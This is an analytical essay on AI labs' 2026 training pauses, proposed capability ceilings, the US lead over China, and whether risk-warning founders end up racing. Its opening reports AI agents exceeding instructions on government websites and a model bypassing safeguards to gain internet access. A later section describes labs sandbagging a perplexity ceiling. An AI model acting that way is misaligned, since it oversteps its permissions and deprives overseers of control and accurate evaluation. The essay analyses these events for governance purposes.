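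In September OpenAI halted training again. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reports that the announcement came hours after the company disclosed that its agents had exceeded their instructions on federal websites. In one case they had taken public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere. OpenAI promised to resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", and expected to have to pause again. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, gives a more direct cause, an internal model that had bypassed its safeguards and gained internet access.

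OpenAI ended this halt on 1 October, after 11 days, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026). The halt therefore began about 20 September, five days before OpenAI announced it. OpenAI did not announce the restart until 23 October, according to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), so the detection lag, in Fudenberg and Koh's terms, was twice as long as the halt. A rival that had joined the halt and relied on public statements could have stayed paused for three weeks while OpenAI trained. OpenAI had not promised to announce its restart, but companies trying to slow down together would need to learn of one within days.

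### A busy autumn

All three leading companies released new models that autumn, although their leaders had endorsed a slower pace in September.

Releases are poor evidence of how fast a company is working at the time, because much of the training happens months earlier. A more damaging finding came on 5 November, when ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its AI systems twice as quickly as in the previous year.

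Anthropic broke no promise by speeding up, since it had promised only to accept evaluators. Amodei had also said that progress would still seem fast under pacing. But faster progress was one of his reasons for alarm, and his own company was contributing to it. Anthropic may have sped up without deciding to, because if Claude does more of the research each month, the company accelerates unless somebody deliberately holds it back.

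### Anthropic's delays

On 30 November Amodei announced the 14-day wait and the delay of pretraining from November to January. Anthropic wanted the extra weeks mainly to better secure its model weights and improve alignment. Amodei wrote that no incident, or credible concern about one, had prompted the delay. If so, the delay is better evidence of his intentions than OpenAI's halts are of Altman's, because an insincere founder would have had less reason to accept the lost time.

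How much Anthropic gives up by pausing for six weeks depends on what one measures. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic's lead were three months, the delay would use up half of it. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) instead estimates how much later dangerous AI would arrive. The forecasting model he and his colleagues use gives a median of two to three days, though they think this is slightly too low. Anthropic's researchers keep working during the delay, so the next model starts later but with better methods.

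These estimates are compatible because Anthropic can lose six weeks of commercial advantage while the world gains only a few days for safety research. The delay is therefore a fairly costly signal that does little to slow the technology.

The 14-day wait might add more delay, because it applies again with each model that advances the frontier. If the wait stayed in force while AI took over AI research, Lifland expects it would delay AI that matches the best human researchers by about two weeks, and delay AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. Both delays are much shorter than Häggström's 84 days. Researchers can presumably keep using older models while they wait. The 60 to 90 day wait that Amodei wants in law would delay the first milestone by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months.

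One commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether the delay was real, since Anthropic might have just finished pretraining some new models and would then be spending those weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that someone inside would expose a fake pause, and a third pointed out that Anthropic was also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to alignment and safety. Amodei says that embedded evaluators have started work at the company. The evaluators could settle the question by publishing Anthropic's training schedule from before the decision.

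The timing allows other readings too. Anthropic announced the delay 11 days after its shares began trading, when it was no longer trying to attract buyers for the offering but already had their money. The delay will end at about the time a new Congress takes office, and lawmakers may be more willing to trust a company that has just held itself back. Mowshowitz considers the longer record mixed. He thinks Anthropic sometimes does the right thing to its own disadvantage, sometimes doesn't, and sometimes has its choices forced in ways that outsiders can't easily see.

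### A ceiling on intelligence

OpenAI responded within hours with a proposal but no delay. In *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, argue that labs should agree to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits could rise as safety methods and human abilities improve, but a lab would have to show that it had enough safeguards before passing each one. They would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control of the future, and they think every frontier lab should be willing to make the same commitment.

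That sounds like a promise to stop, but it lacks the details that would let anybody rely on it. Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the post names no first limit, nobody to check compliance, and no consequence for breaking the rules. Anthropic's 2023 policy at least had thresholds and a testing timetable. Altman and Brockman say that OpenAI's September halt came "at a real competitive cost", and they argue that shared rules would keep careful labs from falling behind. The argument is reasonable, but a company can use it to justify waiting for everybody else.

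For a common yardstick they suggest perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text. If the model gives probability *p*ᵢ to the word (or piece of a word) that really comes next at position *i*, then over *N* positions

perplexity = exp(−(1/*N*) Σ log *p*ᵢ).

A model that gave the right word a probability of 1/2 at one position and 1/8 at the next would have a perplexity of 4 across the two positions, the same as if it had chosen among four equally likely words each time. Lower perplexity means better prediction, and OpenAI calls the measure its "closest approximation of model IQ".

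Perplexity has advantages as a yardstick because a lab can measure it during pretraining, long before release, and the result is a number rather than a judgment. But scores are comparable only if every lab uses the same text and adjusts for how its model divides that text into pieces. Perplexity also misses much of what a model later learns, through reinforcement learning, about acting in the world. And a lab that wanted to stay under the ceiling would have a reason to make its model look worse than it is, which it could easily do by adding noise to the model's answers. Inspectors would therefore have to run the tests themselves, with access to the original model and on text the lab had never seen.

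Someone would also have to decide when safeguards were good enough for the next step. Lifland doubts that current science can settle this without contested judgment calls. He would rather cap the computing power that companies use for AI research, which inspectors could measure more directly. He still thinks governments should have the power to block dangerous models, because the alternative is to trust companies to weigh the risks of their own work.

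### The lead over China

In his September essay, Amodei argues that American companies should slow down by no more than their lead over Chinese developers. If they lose more time than that, he says, Chinese projects will pull ahead and endanger national security. The lead is therefore the time the companies can use for safety.

Amodei writes that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models, so the budget may often be smaller than that. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post thinks Chinese companies have started to fall further behind, because Anthropic and OpenAI have made it harder to train on their models' outputs.

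If American companies went at half speed while Chinese companies continued at full speed, a six-month lead would last 12 months. In that time the Americans would make only six months' worth of progress, so they would gain six months for safety work.

| Lead at the start | Time until China catches up, with American companies at half speed | Extra time for safety work |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 6 months | 3 months |
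| 6 months | 12 months | 6 months |
| 12 months | 24 months | 12 months |

Going slower or faster changes how long the lead lasts, but the total in the last column always equals the lead. Amodei hopes for an extra year or two. By his own estimate, American companies could just reach one year if the lead were at its largest and they used all of it.

The budget could be larger if Chinese progress depends partly on American progress. Chinese developers train on the outputs of American models and copy published methods, so they might slow somewhat if the Americans did. The United States could also lengthen the lead, and Amodei supports three bills, which Mowshowitz lists as the MATCH, AI Overwatch and Chip Security acts.

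Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States can't just stop while China continues, but asks what the lead is for. He objects that Amodei does not explain which capabilities matter, how large an advantage would have to be, or how a slightly better model would outweigh manufacturing, energy and alliances. If AI did become that powerful, Bauschard adds, it is unclear why the United States would still control it. His objection affects how much time American companies could give up for safety. If being a few months behind for a while would do little harm, they could give up more than their whole lead.

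Lifland starts from a similar position but concludes that the United States should pause AI research as soon as possible and then negotiate with China. He thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead, so a deal with China is probably necessary. The pause is meant partly to convince China that the United States is serious. If China refused and kept racing, he would have the United States resume development as slowly as it could without losing. Amodei, in his post of 6 December, would have American companies pause only once China had agreed.

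They disagree mainly about how the Chinese government would react to an American pause, and there is little evidence on that. In September Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to share information about AI dangers and coordinate on safety, and the two countries are setting up a hotline for reporting incidents. Trump also told reporters that week that the United States would not be "putting on brakes", because it was far ahead and meant to stay there. That remark would give Chinese officials little reason to expect American restraint.

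Amodei's limit applies to the American companies together. If Anthropic alone delayed its next model by a year, the American lead would shrink only by Anthropic's lead over OpenAI and Google DeepMind, so those are the competitors it has to worry about when deciding how long to wait.

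## Can one predict which critics will end up competing?

Investors funded AI companies, researchers joined them and lawmakers listened to them before the companies showed how much restraint they would keep. A good forecast when the companies were young would have helped all three groups.

The question is whether someone who knows a founder's warnings and circumstances at the start can forecast defection to competition, which means giving up a declared policy of restraint in order to compete. Such foresight is easy to confuse with the feeling, years later, that the defection was bound to happen. In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff had people read about a little-known nineteenth-century war and judge how likely each possible ending had been. Those who already knew how the war ended judged that ending more likely than the others did. Similarly, when Anthropic released Claude 3 in March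 2024, some forum commenters said they had always expected the company to push the frontier. They may have, but only forecasts made beforehand can show whether anyone could have predicted it.

A founder's own statements also matter. Nobody needed to predict that Altman would compete, because he had already said so in private. In May 2015 he wrote to Musk that humanity almost certainly could not be stopped from developing AI, so it would be good "for someone other than Google to do it first".

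### The founding record

| Company | Early warning or restraint | Later conduct | Was it a reversal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind (2010) | In 2011 its co-founder Shane Legg called AI his "number 1 risk for this century"; the founders reportedly sold to Google in 2014 on condition that nobody used their technology for weapons | Competed directly with OpenAI from 2023; in 2025 Hassabis co-wrote the post announcing AI principles without Google's old pledge on weapons | On weapons, yes; it had not promised to stay out of a race |
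| OpenAI (2015) | Altman called superhuman AI probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence; OpenAI promised openness, and later to step aside for a safer project | Kept the design of GPT-4 secret in 2023 and dropped the promise to step aside in 2026 | Yes, on both promises |
| Anthropic (2021) | Early staff gave the impression that it would not push the frontier | Advertised Claude 3 in 2024 as setting new industry benchmarks, and was a front-runner by 2026 | Disputed |
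| xAI (2023), now SpaceXAI | In March 2023 Musk signed a public letter asking labs to pause their largest training runs for at least six months | Had registered xAI 13 days earlier, and launched it that July | He had promised nothing about his own company |
| Safe Superintelligence (2024) | Said it would release nothing before a safe superintelligence | Had released nothing by late August 2026, when investors expected a first model | Not by then |

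Musk is the easiest case to predict and the least informative. On the day of the letter, anyone could have found xAI in Nevada's company register. He later said he would pause AI if he could, but that this was unrealistic. Three years after the letter, xAI was still competing, and *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) lists its Grok 4.5 among the new models of July 2026.

Anthropic is the hardest case because people disagree about what it promised. A commenter on the forum post *Anthropic AI made the right call* listed the main claims. Dustin Moskovitz, a Facebook co-founder and early Anthropic investor, said Amodei had committed to him that Anthropic would not "meaningfully advance the frontier". Senior staff privately gave safety researchers the impression that the company would stay at or behind the frontier, although nobody has produced quotations. The writer Gwern Branwen talked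 with Amodei in October 2022 and understood that Anthropic would build leading models for research but release only its second-best ones, and let rivals move first. An employee from that period remembered a looser policy of thinking carefully about each release.

A promise to stay behind the frontier is much stronger than a promise to stay at it, and people who wanted to hear the stronger promise may have heard it. Anthropic wrote publicly in March 2023 that it did not wish to speed up progress in AI capabilities. The next month, TechCrunch reported on an investor document in which the company planned to build a model ten times as capable as any then available, at a cost of about $1 billion. Anthropic's intention to compete was therefore visible about a year before Claude 3.

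These five cases are not independent. Altman and Musk started OpenAI partly because they distrusted Google's control of DeepMind, in which Musk had invested. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI, and so did Sutskever before he started Safe Superintelligence. The founders knew one another, read many of the same arguments and reacted to one another's companies. A pattern found in all five cases might therefore be specific to that circle rather than common to critics of dangerous technology.

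### Critics who stayed out

Most critics never start a frontier lab. More than 30,000 people signed the 2023 letter, and very few of them later founded one. A public warning alone is therefore almost useless for predicting whether someone will compete.

Connor Leahy is a more useful comparison because he knew how to train large models and did start a company. In 2020 he co-founded EleutherAI, a volunteer group that built and published models similar to OpenAI's. Two years later he co-founded Conjecture, a venture-funded AI safety company in London. Conjecture sold a few products, but by 2025 it had not joined the frontier race, and Leahy was campaigning against superintelligence. It isn't clear how much of this was restraint. Conjecture never had nearly enough money to train a frontier model, so Leahy may not have faced the choice that Amodei did.

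Eliezer Yudkowsky moved in the opposite direction from the founders in the table. In 2000 he started an institute to build advanced AI. Within a few years he had decided that nobody knew how to do this safely, and the institute turned to research on that problem. He later called for a worldwide halt. Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited AI researchers, signed the 2023 letter. In 2025 he launched LawZero, which is trying to build AI that has no goals of its own but, as a nonprofit, has no investors to repay.

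People who decline to take part are easy to overlook. Few people know that Wei Dai, an early writer on AI risk, turned down a chance to invest in Anthropic. Suppose 1,000 people warn about a technology and ten of them start companies. Six of the companies compete, while the other four fail or turn to something smaller. Years later, the public remembers the six and one of the others, and concludes that six out of seven such founders end up competing. The true figure is six out of ten for founders and 0.6% for all the critics.

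Whether a company gets counted as a case also depends on its success in the race. If Anthropic had kept its models private after 2022 and run out of money, it probably wouldn't appear on any list of safety companies that gave in, or on any list of those that held firm.

### Selection, drift and learning

One explanation for the record is selection, meaning only people willing to race start frontier labs. If so, founders should show that willingness from the start and compete whether or not anyone later pressures them. Altman's email fits this well. So does Anthropic's argument that careful labs must be at the frontier because powerful AI will arrive anyway. *Two Anthropics*, an essay on the company's history, traces that argument back to the company's founding. A founder who believes it already has a reason to compete before hiring anyone.

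The earlier work of Anthropic's founders also suggested that they would compete. Four of the seven had co-written OpenAI's 2020 paper on scaling laws, which showed how predictably language models improve with more data and computing power. One person who left OpenAI with Amodei told the journalist Karen Hao that rising training costs meant "we're on a clock".

Drift is the idea that founders start out restrained and that money, staff and rivals gradually change them. If so, promises should weaken after large investments or rivals' successes, and companies under less commercial pressure should keep theirs longer. Anthropic raised $124 million in May 2021, and *Two Anthropics* puts its value at $183 billion by September 2025 and $380 billion by February 2026, the month it withdrew its promise to pause. Safe Superintelligence, which had no customers, kept its restraint for at least two years.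 But drift can't explain why Musk, who was rich enough to start without anyone's permission, competed at once.

Founders usually explain their changes of position by saying they learned something. If that is sincere, the changes should follow evidence that outsiders can also see, and should sometimes lead founders to slow down. Amodei's call for slower progress in September 2026 fits this pattern, because it followed an attack by a rival's agents and a speed-up in research. The earlier changes are harder to explain by evidence about danger. When ChatGPT and GPT-4 showed in 2022 and 2023 how fast AI was improving, Hinton and Bengio became more worried and urged restraint, while the lab founders competed harder. The founders could reply that they had learned about their rivals, not about the danger, and ChatGPT did show that holding back a model would not prevent a race.

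Probability theory offers a further test. If *p* is the chance a founder now gives to competing being right, and *p*′ is the chance they will give later, then a founder who learns without bias should have

E[*p*′] = *p*.

A founder's later belief may be higher or lower than their present one, but on average the two should be equal, because a founder who expects to become more convinced should be more convinced already. Suppose a founder starts at 20%, and an outsider with the same information can predict that four out of five such founders will end at 90%. Even if the fifth ends at zero, the average is 72%. Either the founder should have started much higher or something besides evidence will change their mind. So if an observer can reliably forecast defection from public information, founders are probably not changing their minds through learning alone. The cases of five founders who all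 lived through the same surprise, the success of ChatGPT, cannot show that something besides learning changed their minds.

Selection seems to best explain why these founders competed at all, while drift seems to better explain when they gave up particular promises. An observer in 2021 could reasonably have predicted that Anthropic would work at the frontier, but would have found it much harder to predict that the company would publish a promise to pause in 2023 and withdraw it in 2026.

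### Forecasts made in advance

Few people made forecasts precise enough to score, and some of the best came from the founders themselves.

| Forecast or expectation | Date | Result |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI would share less of its work as it got closer to building AI (Sutskever, in an email to Musk, who replied "Yup") | January 2016 | Right |
| OpenAI had a 0% chance of mattering beside Google without a dramatic change in its resources (Musk, in an email) | December 2018 | Never tested, because OpenAI took $1 billion from Microsoft seven months later |
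| Anthropic would release only second-best models (Branwen's understanding) | October 2022 | Right for Claude's first year on the market, wrong by 2026 at the latest |
| Conjecture had no clear plan for balancing profit and safety (anonymous forum critics) | June 2023 | A worry more than a forecast; Conjecture had not joined the frontier race by 2025 |
| Scaling policies would allow companies to promise more than they delivered (Siméon Campos, a safety researcher) | October 2023 | Largely right about Anthropic's promise to pause |

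A month after OpenAI's launch, while the public was still reading about openness, Sutskever thought the company should eventually stop sharing its science. His forecast was right because he was describing a plan. Outsiders could not have made the same forecast by studying his character, but they could have asked him what "open" would mean in ten years.

Forecasters who had given probabilities would still be hard to tell apart. The Brier score is the average of (*p* − *o*)², where *p* is the forecast and *o* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower is better. Suppose the first four of the five companies in the founding record count as having competed at the frontier, and Safe Superintelligence counts as not having done so by August 2026. Forecasters who had said 90% for every company and those who had said 70% would both score exactly 0.17, while those who had always said 50%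 would score 0.25. People who expected competition therefore score better than people who had no idea, but we can't tell from this record how confident they should have been.

### Races in the laboratory

Experimenters can watch many races from the start, so they don't have to rely on the famous ones people remember. For *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited 471 people online and analysed the choices of 338. Participants played the race game described earlier in pairs, choosing between Safe moves and faster but riskier Unsafe ones. The game lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each one, so it averaged nine rounds. The player who was ahead at the end won 100 points, but their chance of losing everything rose with their share of Unsafe choices, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or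 90%.

Against a rival who always plays Safe, the expected points are:

| Maximum risk | Always play Safe | Always play Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 109 |
| 60% | 59 | 49 |
| 90% | 59 | 12 |

The researchers found no difference in how safely people played at 90% and at 60%, though they had predicted safer play at 90%. They had also expected a player's general taste for risk, measured beforehand with a choice of gambles, to predict Unsafe choices, but it did not. If these results carried over to founders, personality tests would be of little use in predicting who races.

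Other results came from exploratory analysis, done after the researchers had seen the data. In a model with simple additive effects, players had about 2.3 times the odds of choosing Unsafe if their opponent had just done so. Players who began with Unsafe were somewhat more likely to choose it later. Players who were ahead tended to play more safely if both had just played Safe, but this was statistically significant in only one version of the analysis. In the model the researchers had registered in advance, even the effect of the opponent's last move fell just short of significance. Together, these variables explained very little of what people did from one round to the next.

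*Humans Are More Diverse* compared 340 of the human players with seven language models playing the same game, with 60 player records from each model. Over the first five rounds, people chose Unsafe 56% of the time. The models ranged from 17% for GPT-5-nano to 83% for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, with Claude Opus 5 at 33%. People's choices varied much more from player to player than most models' did.

Such models probably don't understand the game well enough to stand in for people. When the researchers tested a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, in detail, it recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out how a move changed the state of the race only 22% of the time. Prompts also mattered a great deal. In races with three to five players, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 20% of the time when it was in front. That rose to 63% when the researchers described its executive as willing to take large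 risks.

One result from the human players supports the point about famous cases. Winners had chosen Unsafe 16 percentage points more often than losers, partly because Unsafe moves a player forward faster. Someone who studied only the winners would therefore overestimate how recklessly people play.

Tabletop games come closer to real politics but offer less control. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws lessons from 43 sessions of Intelligence Rising, a game in which players act as governments and AI companies. A race between the companies generally emerged. Players running companies stressed safety when talking to governments but often gave it low priority internally, and cooperation usually required a government to impose it. These findings are the recollections of the three people who ran the sessions, who had also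 designed the game to resemble a race.

None of this work tests founders directly. The players had not warned anyone about the technology, promised restraint or spent years building a company, and in the online experiment an Unsafe choice endangered only the player who made it. More importantly, researchers put every player into a race. Real founders choose to enter one, so an experiment like this can show how a rival's conduct affects people but not which people would enter. To learn that, researchers would have to let some participants stay out for a smaller, certain payment, then compare those who entered with those who didn't.

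### Early signs

The founding record suggests some things an observer could check in a company's first years. These rules of thumb come from a handful of related cases, so each should shift a forecast only moderately.

| What to check | Makes competition more likely | Makes it less likely |
|---|---|---|
| What the safety plan requires | Models at the frontier | Smaller or older models |
| What the founders did before | Built the largest models of their time | Studied models that others had built |
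| Who pays | Investors who need a very large return | Grants, or a product that already covers its costs |
| Where the promise of restraint stands | In private assurances, or a policy the company can amend | In a contract that an outsider can enforce |
| What happens after a rival's release | The company brings its own release forward | It keeps to its schedule |
| How the founder explains a change | By general reference to competition | By an event the founder had named in advance |

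The first and third factors in the table probably matter most. A founder whose safety plan requires frontier models must keep up with the frontier, and one who has taken billions from investors must eventually earn billions. The table omits solemn warnings because founders who raced and critics who stayed out both gave them, so they don't help predict who will compete.

An observer could have applied these signs to Safe Superintelligence before the outcome was known. The company had gone two years without selling anything while rivals released one model after another, which suggested restraint. But it was founded to build superintelligence, and Sutskever had helped create the field's largest models. He had also said in 2025 that he might release something earlier than planned. In July 2026 the company gained access to Nvidia's newest computing platform, according to SiliconANGLE's *Ilya Sutskever’s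 Safe Superintelligence gets access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform* (2026). By August it had raised $7 billion, according to Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026). 机器之心's *Ilya新模型要来了？* (2026) adds that the investor Gavin Baker had said on a podcast that the company planned to release its first model that month. At that point, an observer should have thought the company more likely than not to give up its original restraint and compete.
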